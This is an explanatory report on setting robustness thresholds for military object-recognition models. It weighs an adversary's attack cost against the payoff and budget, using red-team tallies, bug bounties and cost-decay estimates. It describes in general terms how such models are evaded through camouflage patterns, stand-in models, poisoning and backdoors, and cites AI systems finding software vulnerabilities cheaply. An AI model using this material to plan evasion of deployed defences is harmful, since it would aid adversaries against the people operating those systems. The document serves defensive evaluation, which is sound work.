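# Comparing the Cost of Attacking Military AI with the Adversary's Payoff and Resources

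## What it means for a model to be robust enough by cost

Armed forces use machine-learning models, which are programs that learn a task from examples, to find and identify objects in images from cameras, radar and infrared sensors. An enemy has a reason to make these models fail. Nobody can yet prove that such a model will withstand every attack, so a military buyer who requires that proof cannot yet buy one. The buyer can instead judge robustness by cost, asking whether breaking the model would cost an adversary more than the result is worth or more than the adversary can spend. If either is true for each adversary that matters, the model is robust enough by cost, even though a laboratory with time and money could break it.

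An adversarial attack deliberately makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output that helps the attacker. Fog that hides a truck from the model is not an attack, because nobody intended it. The taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks partly by when they happen. In a poisoning attack, the adversary tampers with the model's training, for instance by adding altered pictures to its training data. In an evasion attack, the adversary changes the input to a model already in service. NIST's examples of evasion include stop signs that models classified as speed limit signs, and altered images that made driverless cars swerve into the oncoming lane.

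In war, an adversary can evade a model without using a computer. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a study of AI testing for the US Air Force, points out that even strong cyber defences leave an adversary free to use camouflage, concealment and deception. These methods require only control over part of the scene that the sensors record, which the adversary has.

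In a hypothetical case, an army wants to buy a vehicle-recognition model for its reconnaissance drones. The drones photograph an area, the model marks every vehicle it finds, and analysts look only at the marked pictures, so an adversary wants the model to miss its vehicles. The army considers two possible adversaries. One is an armed group with a few trucks and hardly any technical staff. It is a non-state actor, meaning a group or individual outside any government, though a government may supply it. The other is a state with laboratories and an intelligence service. Either might paint its vehicles with a pattern that makes the model miss them, or hang printed netting on them.

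Before buying the model, the army has a red team test it. A red team is a group of people whom the defender employs to attack a system as an adversary would. The team paints and drapes trucks, flies the drone over them and notes which ones the model misses. If the team finds a pattern that works, the supplier retrains the model on pictures of that pattern, and the team then finds another one.

Hardening a model against attack has no natural end. NIST describes a history of defences that seemed effective against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, and it cites theoretical results implying that full robustness may be mathematically impossible without further assumptions. The National Academies committee found that defences built against known attacks do not work against novel ones. It also judged it intractable to test for every trigger of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an adversary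 plants during training and sets off later. NIST and the committee both report that models often lose ordinary accuracy as they gain robustness, so the army could end up with a drone that is harder to fool with painted trucks but misses more of the unpainted ones.

So the army needs an acceptance threshold, the value that a measured property must reach before the buyer accepts the model. NIST deliberately leaves open how an organisation should set this value, and it does not recommend how much risk to tolerate. It does give a hint in a passage mainly about generative models such as chatbots, where it says that testing before release can raise the difficulty of an attack above would-be attackers' "threshold of effort or capability". Effort and capability are separate limits, because an adversary may be able to mount an attack but not think it worth the trouble, or want to mount it but lack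 the means.

### From ciphers to classifiers

Cryptographers were the first to define "strong enough" by the cost of an attack. They estimate what an adversary would spend to break a cipher with the cheapest available tools and the best known techniques, and they state the cipher's strength as that amount of work. Schechter (2002), in *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security*, proposed rating software the same way, by its "cost to break". He reasoned that a system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from an adversary out for money, provided the adversary cannot spread the cost over ten or more thefts. Economists and engineers were then starting to study the incentives in computer security; Anderson (2020), in the *Economics* chapter of his security engineering textbook, dates the field from a workshop at Berkeley in June 2002. Work on machine learning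 soon followed. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game against an adversary who incurs a cost for every change to a message. A year later Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, defined the minimal adversarial cost of a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into classes) as the cost of the cheapest input that it will label harmless. Attack costs are harder to establish for models than for ciphers, because an analyst can count the operations in the best known attack on a cipher, whereas the buyer of a vehicle-recognition model mostly has to try attacks to find out what they cost.

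### The three comparisons

The attack cost, *C*, is everything the adversary must spend to make the model fail in the way the adversary wants. Part of this is the development cost of finding a pattern that the model misses, which the adversary pays once, before the first use. The rest is the cost per use, which here covers printing the pattern and attaching it to each truck. *C* refers to the cheapest attack that works, since an adversary has no reason to choose a more expensive one.

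**Is the attack worthwhile?** Let *V* be the payoff, what a successful attack is worth to the adversary, and *p* the chance that the attack succeeds. The expected payoff is *p* times *V*, and the attack is worthwhile if

*C* < *pV*.

A pattern that works on only some of the drone's passes has a smaller expected payoff than one that works on all of them, though both may cost the same to print. Both sides of the inequality have to cover the same number of uses. As Schechter pointed out in the footnote, a pattern that is too expensive for one truck may be worth the cost for a whole convoy.

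Dalvi and colleagues use the same rule in their model of spam, and their definition of the payoff is worth copying because it counts the loss the adversary avoids as well as the gain. The payoff is the adversary's utility when the classifier passes a malicious item as innocent, minus its utility when the classifier catches the item. The adversary disguises the item only if the disguise costs less than this difference. For the armed group, the payoff of a missed truck is the difference in value between a truck that gets through and one that the army finds. The cost of a disguise also includes any usefulness the item loses. Just as a spammer will not alter an email so heavily that it stops selling the product, the armed group will not wrap a truck so thoroughly that it cannot drive.

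The payoff is what the adversary gains from the attack, which may differ a good deal from what the defender loses. One truckload of ammunition could determine the outcome of the armed group's fighting season, even if the army would barely notice the loss.

**Is the attack affordable?** Let *B* be the budget: the money, people and time that the adversary can give to this attack. The attack is affordable if

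*C* ≤ *B*.

An adversary's budget for an attack is much smaller than its total wealth. A state with a huge defence ministry may have only a few people who can do this work, and may need them for other jobs. Money, people and time also can't be freely exchanged, so the inequality has to hold for each. An attack that takes a year to develop is no use to a group that must move its trucks next month, however much money it has.

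**Who can keep going?** Attacks rarely come once. Let *R* be what the defender spends on answering one round of attack, which for the army means noticing that trucks are slipping through, collecting new pictures, retraining and retesting the model, and loading it onto every drone. The comparison is

*R* / *C*,

with *C* now standing for what the attacker spends on mounting that round. This is a cost-exchange ratio, a kind of measure familiar from missile defence. Above one, the defender pays more per round than the attacker does, and whether it can carry on depends on how much each side has to spend. Dalvi and colleagues had this problem in view in 2004: classifiers lost accuracy after deployment as adversaries learned to defeat them, and the only remedy was for people to rebuild them by hand, over and over. Among the fields with such arms races they listed aerial surveillance, where targets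 wear ever more sophisticated camouflage.

The ratio concerns what happens after an attack, whereas the two inequalities concern whether a sensible adversary attacks at all. An army that can repair its model cheaply and quickly might accept one that adversaries can afford to break.

### When the model passes

A rational adversary attacks only if the attack is both worthwhile and affordable:

*C* < *pV* and *C* ≤ *B*.

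It follows that the model passes against that adversary if either condition fails. Leaving exact ties aside, the attack cost has to exceed the lower of two amounts, the expected payoff and the budget:

*C* > min(*pV*, *B*).

If the army can show that a working pattern costs more than the armed group could ever spend, it doesn't need to estimate what a missed truck is worth to the group. This makes the army's work easier, because the group might value a missed truck enormously and the army may have no good way to put a figure on that. The state can pay for almost any attack on a drone's model, so the army probably has to show instead that hiding vehicles from this model is worth less to the state than the attack would cost. The model can therefore pass against both adversaries for different reasons.

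It does have to pass against both. For each adversary *i* in scope, the condition is

*C*ᵢ > min(*p*ᵢ*V*ᵢ, *B*ᵢ).

A wide margin against the armed group does not make up for a shortfall against the state, because it takes only one adversary with the motive and the means to carry out an attack. The cost also has a subscript for the adversary, since the same attack can cost one adversary more than another. Someone with a copy of the model can search for a weak spot at a desk, while someone without one must guess or test patterns under a real drone. The National Academies committee thought that attacks requiring unimpeded access to the model are unlikely to be practical against well-protected air force systems. It added that an adversary may develop an attack on a more accessible model and find that it also works on the target. Adversaries can also share attacks. If the state develops a pattern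 and gives it to the armed group, the group pays only for paint and netting, so an assessment that treats the two separately will overstate the group's cost.

This standard assumes that the adversary weighs cost against gain fairly accurately. An adversary who overrates the payoff may attack at a loss and defeat a model that counted as robust enough.

A model that is not robust enough by this standard may still be the right one to use. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) analyses the choice between an ordinary model and a robust one as a game in which the adversary is inclined to attack when the reward is high and the running costs and the penalty for getting caught are low. If the adversary can influence only a small share of the inputs, a rational defender may still prefer the ordinary model, even knowing that attacks will come. This argument suits a filter that handles a large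 volume of harmless traffic better than it suits a reconnaissance drone, because the few vehicles the adversary controls are the ones the drone is meant to find.

### The usual research measure

Researchers seldom report robustness in these terms. Their usual measure is accuracy under input changes of limited size. The tester takes an image *x* that the model classifies correctly and searches for an altered image *x′* that does the most damage to the model's answer, subject to

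‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*.

The left side is a mathematical distance between the two images, such as the largest change to any single pixel, and *ε* is a limit that the tester picks. The limit is meant to keep the change too slight for a person to notice and to ensure that a picture of a truck is still a picture of a truck. The score is the share of test images that the model still gets right after the worst change the tester can find within the limit.

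*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) defines the adversary's cost as a weighted sum of how far each feature has moved from its value in the input the adversary would most like to send. The weights reflect how costly each feature is to change. If they are all equal, the sum reduces to plain distance. According to Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, researchers largely replaced the cost formulation with distance limits after the discovery that tiny changes could defeat image classifiers.

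For the army, the distance is a poor measure of what an attack costs. Netting over a truck is cheap, but it changes thousands of pixels so much that it falls far outside any reasonable *ε*. A faint change to every pixel in the drone's picture falls well inside the limit, but the adversary would probably have to break into the camera or its data link to make it. A model could therefore score very well on the research measure and still fail against netting. The measure also counts every success equally, although an adversary would pay far more to hide a missile launcher than a water truck. Kireev and colleagues make both criticisms about tabular data, such as the records that a bank's fraud detector reads, and they present images as a different case. A physical vehicle under a drone seems closer to their bank records than to the digital images in the research literature, because the adversary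 pays for materials and labour and doesn't need to keep the pixel changes small.

The research measure is convenient because a laboratory can compute it without knowing anything about the enemy. A cost threshold depends on estimates of the adversary's abilities and goals, which Kireev and colleagues concede are hard for the defender to make. They argue that the defender needs only a lower bound on the adversary's costs, since a model that is robust at that level is also robust against anyone for whom the attack costs more. A successful red team instead provides an upper bound, showing that the attack costs no more than the team spent but not how much less a cleverer adversary would pay.

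## Estimating what an attack costs

To put a figure on *C*, the army lists everything an adversary would have to buy or do, prices each item, and separates what the adversary pays once from what it pays for every truck. Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory that also runs red teams, divides the work in much the same way. Sandia's *Red Team Metrics v1.0* (2008) sorts an attacker's costs into discovery (spotting an opportunity), development (creating the attack) and execution (carrying it out). Discovery and development together make up the development cost, *D*, and execution is the cost per use, *c*. An adversary that uses one finished attack *n* times therefore pays

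*C* = *D* + *nc*.

### The cost items

An adversary first needs intelligence about the model. It has to learn that a model screens the drone's pictures, which cameras the drone carries, how high it flies, and what the analysts do with pictures that the model leaves unmarked. It can learn some of this for free by watching the sky, but it may need an informant to find out what type of model the supplier used.

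The adversary also needs data, mainly pictures of its own vehicles from above. It can photograph them from a commercial drone, so ordinary colour pictures are cheap. Infrared or radar pictures cost more, because the adversary must find a sensor similar to the army's.

With enough data, the adversary can train a stand-in model that makes roughly the same decisions as the army's model. It searches for patterns that defeat the stand-in, then tries them on the army's model. The National Academies committee warned that they may work there too. Training and searching both take computing power, which the adversary can rent.

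Skilled labour may well be the largest expense. The attacker needs people to build the stand-in, write the search program and work out why a pattern that succeeds on a screen fails on a muddy truck. For comparison, CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank, reports that sophisticated cyberattacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour.

Access means getting hold of the target itself, perhaps from a crashed drone or through an employee of the supplier. It partly replaces other items, since an adversary with a copy of the model needs no stand-in and fewer trials. Without a copy, it has to test disguised trucks under a real drone, which is slow and gives results that are hard to interpret. If no patrol turns up, the model may have missed the truck, or an analyst may have seen it and done nothing. The adversary therefore has to repeat each trial several times, and it may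 lose trucks.

The adversary pays fielding costs for each use. Here, they cover printing and fitting the netting, replacing it when it fades or tears, and the time the truck spends out of service.

The last item is the risk of being caught. Its cost to the adversary is the chance of detection multiplied by the resulting loss. For a criminal, the loss might be a prison term. Here, much of the loss is the attack itself, because the army can retrain the model once it recognises the pattern, and the adversary then has to develop a new attack. The exposure probability is the chance that one use reveals the attack and leads to such a repair. An analyst can treat exposure as a cost of each use or as a limit on the number of uses, but counting it both ways would overstate the adversary's difficulties. The army treats it as a limit, so its estimate of the cost per use leaves exposure out.

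In the example, the red team has found a netting pattern that works. The army adds up what the team spent and then estimates what an adversary would have paid for the things the team received free, such as details of the camera and the model. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Paid once | Paid per use |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence about the model | $250,000 | |
| Data | $150,000 | |
| Stand-in model | $100,000 | |
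| Computing | $50,000 | |
| Skilled labour | $850,000 | |
| Access | $200,000 | |
| Trials | $400,000 | |
| Fielding | | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,000,000** | **$5,000** |

Hiding one truck once would cost $2,005,000. Hiding trucks a hundred times with the same pattern would cost $2.5 million, or $25,000 each time.

A total in dollars doesn't show whether the adversary can buy every item in it. Sandia advises treating money as a multiplier of other resources, because the adversary must turn it into people, skills and tools, and may fail. An armed group with $2 million might still find nobody able to build the stand-in. Sandia also recommends asking several experts for estimates, and performing and measuring the attack where the defender can afford to. The army did this for most of the table, but its figures for intelligence and access are guesses about the adversary's spending.

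### Offering a reward

The army could also offer money for a working attack and see at what price someone supplies one. This idea comes from Schechter, who defined a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost for anyone to find and exploit a vulnerability in it. The expected cost includes failed searches. If a search costs $200,000 and succeeds one time in ten, a working attack has an expected cost of $2 million, although an attacker who succeeds on the first search pays only $200,000. The measure is stricter than the cost for one named adversary because it is based on whoever in the world could do the job most cheaply.

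Schechter proposed two ways to use a reward to estimate a product's cost to break. To learn how weak a rival's product is, a firm offers a price for one working attack on it. If a tester sells at that price, a criminal could have bought the same attack for the same amount, so the rival's cost to break is no higher than the price. To show how strong its own product is, the firm offers a reward for every new vulnerability and repairs each one until the reports stop. It can then claim that its cost to break is at least the reward, because anyone able to find another vulnerability for less would have had a reason to do so.

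A high fixed reward would overpay for flaws that are easy to find, so Schechter suggested starting the reward low and raising it over time. A tester who has found a flaw would like to wait for a higher reward but risks getting nothing if someone else reports the flaw first. The reward at the time of the report therefore gives a rough idea of what the flaw cost to find.

Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, recognised Schechter's scheme as a kind of reversed Dutch auction. In a Dutch auction, the seller starts with a very high price and lowers it until a buyer accepts. In Schechter's scheme, one buyer raises the price until one of many sellers accepts. In Ozment's example, a company offers $100 for a security flaw in an unreleased program, and the reward reaches $436 after fourteen days without a report. He preferred this format to sealed bids because the offer is always open, so a tester with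 a flaw to sell has less reason to go to the black market first.

Treating the reward as an auction also exposed its weaknesses. Testers pay to search whether or not they find anything, and they must learn the product first, so a small reward may attract nobody. Ozment suggested a high opening reward to draw testers in, since they pay to learn the product only once and can search more cheaply afterwards. An adversary that has broken the army's model once can probably search more cheaply too. After the supplier retrains the model, the adversary still has its pictures, stand-in and experienced staff, so its second pattern may cost much less than $2 million.

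Other objections concern honesty. A tester can report a flaw, collect the reward, and also sell the flaw to criminals who use it before it is fixed. Ozment proposed withholding part of the reward if that happens, but he thought the problem had no complete solution. Testers can also collude to hold out for a higher price, and a company engineer can plant a flaw for an outside friend to report.

The expense may be the hardest problem for a buyer of military models. A company that advertises a $20,000 reward has to pay at least that for every flaw anyone reports. Ozment expected a rush of reports after a product's release, because customers use it in surroundings the testers never tried. A vehicle model tested over summer farmland has a similar problem when it is first flown over snow. Schechter's method also relies on the reports eventually stopping. When a team can find a new pattern after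 every round of retraining, the reports may not stop at any reward the army is willing to pay.

### A reward for a classified model

Schechter wanted the public to do the testing, and Ozment reports that he wanted every tester to have full access to the product. An army cannot give the public full access to a classified model. It might instead open the reward to twenty people with security clearances, but with so few testers, a successful attack would be much stronger evidence than a failure to find one.

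If one of the twenty claims a reward of $300,000, the army learns that somebody with that degree of access can break the model for about $300,000 or less, so an adversary with similar access and skill may be able to as well. If nobody claims it, the army learns only that none of these twenty people submitted an attack while the offer stood. The person who could attack the model at the lowest cost is probably not among them, and some of them may not have tried, since their employers pay them either way. They may also know one another, which makes it easier to agree to hold out for a higher reward. Ozment's remedy for collusion is to keep the number of testers secret, but that is difficult when the pool is small and its members have all met.

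An unclaimed reward is even harder to interpret when the attack is physical. People can search a program for flaws from home, but to test the vehicle model they need trucks, netting and a drone to photograph them. Unless the army lends the equipment, people may ignore a $300,000 reward because entering costs too much, even if the pattern itself would have been easy to find. Ozment notes that an unclaimed reward only approximates the cost to break, because it also reflects the testers' transaction costs and risks. For a drone model, those costs and risks could make up most of the estimate.

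The army could instead offer the public a reward for breaking an unclassified model of similar design, trained on publicly available pictures. Many more people could search for attacks, and the price would give some idea of what this type of model costs to break. The army would not learn how much protection the secret parts add. It would also be paying strangers to develop attacks that might work on its own drones, and the resale problem would then apply to a weapon in service.

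### Upper and lower bounds

The cheapest attack that works may be one that nobody has thought of. Writing *c*(*a*) for the full expected cost of attack *a*,

*C* = min *c*(*a*), over every attack *a* that works.

Finding one attack *a*₁ gives the red team only an upper bound, *C* ≤ *c*(*a*₁). To show that *C* exceeds the smaller of the expected payoff and the budget, the army needs a lower bound, a cost below which no attack works.

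A red team's successful attack can therefore show that a model fails, but not that it passes. Suppose the state's expected payoff is $3 million and it can easily spend that much. The red team's pattern costs about $2 million, so attacking is worthwhile and the model fails. If the expected payoff is only $1 million, the red team's attack would lose money, but that doesn't mean the model passes, because a cleverer team might find a pattern that costs $200,000.

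Even the upper bound holds only for an adversary in the red team's position. A team with a copy of the model can spend less than an outsider who must build a substitute model and run trials under live drones. The army has to add those costs when it estimates an outsider's attack, so its table includes the costs of intelligence and access.

Now suppose that the supplier retrains the model and a second red team spends another $2 million on it without finding a pattern. It is tempting to conclude that the attack cost is now above $2 million. The result shows only that this team, with its methods, its time and its access, found nothing. Let *s* be the chance that a competent team with $2 million succeeds. If *k* independent teams try, they all fail with probability

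(1 − *s*)^*k*.

If *s* is one half, a single team fails half the time, so one failure is weak evidence. To be 95% confident that *s* is below one in ten, the army would need 29 failures in a row, which would cost $58 million at $2 million each. The teams would also have to be independent, because teams that learned from the same textbooks could all overlook the same cheap attack.

Red teams rarely keep searching until they have evidence that nothing is left to find. *Statistical Review of the Cyber Test Process*, by Lockheed Martin testers including Hankins, Hassan and Ganesh, says that cyber test teams mostly continue until they run out of money or time. A report of "no attack found" may therefore reflect how much money or time the testers had more than how secure the model is. *Red Team Methodology*, from Sandia, warns that a team with the skill to imitate an adversary may still not try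 everything that adversary would, and that nobody will notice unless the team has written down a model of the adversary and measured itself against it. Repeating the exercise could help, but *Testing a collaborative DDoS defense in a red team/blue team exercise*, an account of a US defence research exercise in 2002 and 2003, says such exercises are rare because they are very expensive.

If a team fails to find a working attack, that is some evidence against the existence of a cheap and obvious one, particularly if the team kept a record of what it tried. The army can also use the record to plan the next test. For example, if the team spent three months on printed netting and never tried paint, the army can have the next team try paint.

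A true lower bound has to come from costs that no attacker can avoid. Sandia describes a related method that starts from the harm the owner fears, works backwards through the conditions necessary for it, and looks for a defence that blocks at least one condition on every path. The same reasoning applies when a defence makes a condition expensive instead of impossible. If every working pattern required a copy of the model, and no adversary could obtain a copy for less than $1 million, $1 million would be a lower bound. This argument fails for the vehicle model because an adversary may be able to use a stand-in model instead of a copy. Anyone who disguises a truck must still put something on it, which might give a valid lower bound of a few hundred dollars, but that is too low to deter anybody.

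The army uses $2 million as its estimate for the rest of the calculation. This is the cost of the cheapest attack the army knows about, and the true figure may be lower.

### Work factor in US defence experiments

Around 2000, American defence researchers tried to measure the cost of attacks directly, in effort rather than money. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had red teams attack computer systems in laboratories. Two of its programmes ran more than a dozen such experiments, according to an abstract on Sciweavers. Schudel and Wood proposed comparing the results by adversary work factor, the effort an adversary needs to reach its goal. They hypothesised that this effort can be quantified and gives useful insight into the strengths and weaknesses of complex systems, as quoted in Bellevue University's course material.

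Bellevue compares the idea to burglary ratings for safes, which state how long a safe must withstand a break-in. Those ratings are useful because the effort needed to drill through steel is roughly known and stable. Software and machine-learning models lack that stability, because a new method can cut the time needed to attack a model from a month to an afternoon.

Engineers have written requirements that specify the attacker and the time allowed for planning. In a keynote talk, Sanders presented one for a military messaging system, which had to keep all its critical functions running under sustained attack by a "Class-A" red team with three months of planning. These details make the requirement easy to test, but meeting it doesn't show whether an enemy with six months to plan would succeed.

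Work factor never became a standard measure. Bodeau and Graubart (2013) reviewed it in *Characterizing Effects on the Cyber Adversary*, written for MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. They found an early version, the red team work factor, too vague for good comparisons. They found the concept of adversary work factor appealing, but noted that researchers had used it relatively little and listed it among incomplete vocabularies. Part of the difficulty was that experimenters assumed different environments, so one team's hours could not be compared with another's. Bodeau and Graubart also wanted to know whether a defence makes the adversary's behaviour riskier, for example by revealing its methods or making it easier to identify. A count of hours doesn't measure this risk, which may matter more to a cautious state than the wages do.

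By then, Sandia's red teams had split the single number into parts, recording the cost, time, skills and resources that an attack took to develop and carry out. The army can do the same by keeping the eight items in its table separate. If the price of one changes, the army can update that row without repeating the whole test.

### How an estimate ages

An estimate of an attack's cost is accurate only for the date it was made. The cost usually falls when researchers publish better search methods, when somebody releases a free model that makes a good stand-in for the target, or when a drone crashes in enemy territory with a copy of the model on board. Retraining the model may raise the cost again, but not reliably.

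A simple way to allow for ageing is to assume that the development cost halves at regular intervals. If *D*₀ is the development cost today and *h* is the halving time in months, then after *t* months

*D*(*t*) = *D*₀ × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

The army assumes, for illustration, that *h* is eight months. The $2 million cost falls to $1 million after eight months, $500,000 after sixteen and $250,000 after two years. The cost per use stays at $5,000, because cheaper software does not make netting or the labour of fitting it cheaper. A single use that costs $2,005,000 today would therefore cost $255,000 in two years.

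The army can also turn the formula round and ask when the development cost will reach some level *X* that worries it:

*t* = *h* × log₂(*D*₀ / *X*).

For *X* = $100,000, the answer is about 35 months. A model that meets the threshold on the day of purchase may fail it while the drone is still in service, so the threshold needs an expiry date.

Small changes in the halving time have large effects, as these development costs from the same invented starting point show.

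| Halving time | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $250,000 | $31,000 | $4,000 |
| 8 months | $707,000 | $250,000 | $88,000 |
| 16 months | $1,189,000 | $707,000 | $420,000 |

### Evidence that attacks are getting cheaper

There is little evidence for any particular halving time. Most of it concerns attacks on software, and much of that measures what AI systems can do, not what an attack costs. Capability and cost are separate trends. A system that can complete tasks twice as long might halve the cost of a given attack, cut it by far more, or leave it unchanged if the system is more expensive to use or if labour was never the main expense.

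In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) value an attack on software as the profit from each victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a vulnerability and developing a way to exploit it. The development cost depends little on how many people use the program. A program with 10,000 users is cheaper to break than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so criminals have mostly left small programs alone. Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, could change this by doing skilled reading that used to require a person.

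Carlini and colleagues gave an LLM the code of 200 browser extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 as vulnerable, and the researchers confirmed 19 of them by hand, including three with high-severity flaws. The model saved them the work of searching for flaws, but they still had to check its findings because it could not yet build working attacks itself.

They also report that GPT-4o-mini, a small model, found passwords in a large collection of emails more accurately than the original GPT-4 had, at less than a hundredth of GPT-4's launch price. This kind of figure can be used in the halving formula because it compares the cost of the same job at two dates. However, it covers only the price of computing for one narrow task, and a full attack has many other expenses. On the same emails, LLMs still cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for an older search tool, though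 the LLMs found about twice as many passwords.

Carlini and colleagues wrote about criminals who want money. They expected LLMs to be of little help to states, because states already had the resources they needed and because the LLMs of the time were weaker than human experts. On that reasoning, cheaper labour would change more for armed groups than for states. The comparison with human experts quickly became outdated.

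The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI can complete on its own, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then beat the faster trend, but AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend. A study by the firm Lyptus Research, reported in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024.

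The army's assumed eight months happens to match AISI's older figure, but this does not support the assumption, because AISI measured the length of tasks. It limited each attempt to a fixed amount of text processing so that it could compare models over time, but the price of that processing differs between models. AISI also had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and its experts had timed just over a third of all its tasks. It says the results do not show how well the models' abilities would carry over to attacks on defended systems.

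Some attacks cost little to develop in 2026. *Failure got cheap*, a blog post by lucavauda, collects figures that accompanied Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system in a series of about 1,000 runs that cost less than $20,000, or roughly $20 a run. It also turned a known flaw in Linux into a working attack for under $2,000. Anthropic chose which successes to publish, and the figures come from a single date, so they don't establish a rate of decline. The same post notes that one broker still offers up to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone. That offer doesn't measure the cost of developing the attack, but it suggests that attacks on the best-defended targets have not become cheap.

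If AI makes labour cheaper, the effect depends on how much a shortage of labour was holding attackers back. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that this shortage was the main obstacle. He lists three reasons why cyberattacks have seldom had lasting strategic effects: attackers could not predict the results with confidence, secrecy rules hindered them, and they could not assemble enough experts. He expects AI to help most with the shortage of experts. RAND researchers have also studied people with less skill. In an earlier trial, people with AI assistance generally struggled with hacking tasks, and the assistance made no statistically significant difference. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI available by April 2026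 had made hacking abilities much more widely available, even to people without special expertise.

### From software to vehicle recognition

None of these studies estimates the price of an attack on a perception model, which interprets images or other sensor data. Some of the evidence should still apply, because building a stand-in and searching for patterns is mostly programming, which should become cheaper with AI that writes software well. The most relevant trend may be the one for ordinary software work, though it too measures capability rather than price. AISI calculates from measurements by METR, a research non-profit, that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024.

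The evidence applies less well when the adversary has to test an attack physically. An AI attacking software can try a thousand times on a private copy and lose only the computing bill. An adversary with a copy of the vehicle model can search in the same way. Without one, it has to test patterns under the army's drones, and each attempt takes a truck, a crew and a day on which a drone happens to fly over. A better search program may reduce the number of trials, but the adversary still has to wait for a drone each time.

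The army's table allows a rough correction. Suppose that only the stand-in model, the computing and the skilled labour get cheaper. In the invented figures they add up to $1 million, and the other $1 million for intelligence, data, access and trials stays as it is. With an eight-month halving time,

*D*(*t*) = $1,000,000 + $1,000,000 × 2^(−*t*/8).

After two years the development cost is then $1,125,000 instead of $250,000, and it never falls below $1 million. Which formula is more accurate depends largely on whether the adversary can get a copy of the model, which would remove most of the need for trials. The army cannot rule that out, so it keeps the simpler formula, under which the whole $2 million halves every eight months.

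## Estimating what success is worth to the adversary

The red team's netting cost $2 million to develop and $5,000 for each use. Whether an adversary would pay that much depends on the payoff, which is usually harder to estimate. The army can estimate the cost of an attack by hiring people to attack its model and adding up what they spend, but it has no similar way to find out how badly an enemy commander wants a convoy to arrive.

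### Why payoff is harder to estimate in war

Most criminals want something that has a price. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) models thieves who break into computer systems for money. Such a thief can sell stolen card numbers, trade secrets or access to the victim's computers, or can encrypt the victim's files and demand a ransom. An analyst can look up or guess what each of these pays. A military adversary who stops a drone from noticing a truck gains something that has no market price.

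The enemy's gain from an attack can differ enormously from the army's loss, so the loss is an unreliable estimate of the gain, even though the army knows it better. In October 2016, an attack using Mirai, a program that takes over household devices such as digital cameras, disrupted internet service for thousands of companies in Europe and the United States. In *H-Diplo/ISSF Roundtable 10-6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), Kollars recounts that a security journalist traced Mirai to a turf war over customers who played the video game Minecraft. Its makers probably hoped to gain only a tiny fraction of what the companies lost. The enemy can also gain more than the army loses, as with the armed group's truckload of ammunition.

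The value of success also depends on timing. A fuel truck that gets through in a quiet month saves the adversary a truck and some fuel, but the same truck might decide a battle if it arrives the night before an offensive. The value of a whole weapons programme can change within a year. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) describes how, as Iran's other forces weakened during 2024, its leaders probably came to rely more on their ability to build a bomb for their security, but also to see it as a weakness that could invite attack.

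In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) calls the benefits of cyber operations "highly situational and subjective". She argues that analysts can weigh attack against defence only for a specific operation between specific adversaries. The army therefore needs to estimate the payoff separately for the armed group and for the state, and it may also need separate estimates for peacetime and the first week of a war.

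### Ways to put a price on success

The simplest method is to use the replacement value of whatever the attack saves or destroys. In the example, the army values a saved vehicle at $200,000, with $60,000 for the truck and $140,000 for its load. These figures are invented. Replacement value is a good estimate if the adversary would want to buy another truck and load and could do so in time. A saved truck is worth more than its replacement value to the armed group if sanctions prevent the group from buying trucks, and less if the truck is old and the group would not bother to replace it.

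Another method estimates what the adversary would have to pay for the same effect by other means. An adversary has no reason to pay $1 million for an attack if it can get the same result for $50,000, so the price of the alternative limits what the attack is worth. This method suits targets with no market price, such as a nuclear programme. Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, applied it to Stuxnet, a computer worm from the United States and Israel that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. He compared the worm with an air strike, in which the attackers would probably have lost several fighter jets at about $30 million each and faced casualties, Iranian missiles and a jump in the oil price. He concluded that "in military terms it was a bargain", although he called Stuxnet the most expensive malware in history.

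The estimate depends heavily on which alternative the analyst picks. *Outer Space Cyberattacks* (2024) puts the cost of launching one missile at more than $2 million and that of an exploding drone of the kind used in Ukraine at a few hundred dollars. If either would destroy the target, the drone's cost sets the limit. The alternative must also be one the adversary would use. Air strikes turned out to be a real option against Iran's nuclear programme, since Israel and later the United States attacked strategic targets in Iran by conventional means.

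The army can also ask intelligence officers and former commanders to estimate the value of a saved truck. Each could give a low, a likely and a high figure without seeing the others' answers. To help them, the army could run a wargame in which players fight the same campaign twice, once with the enemy's convoys visible and once with them hidden, and compare the outcomes.

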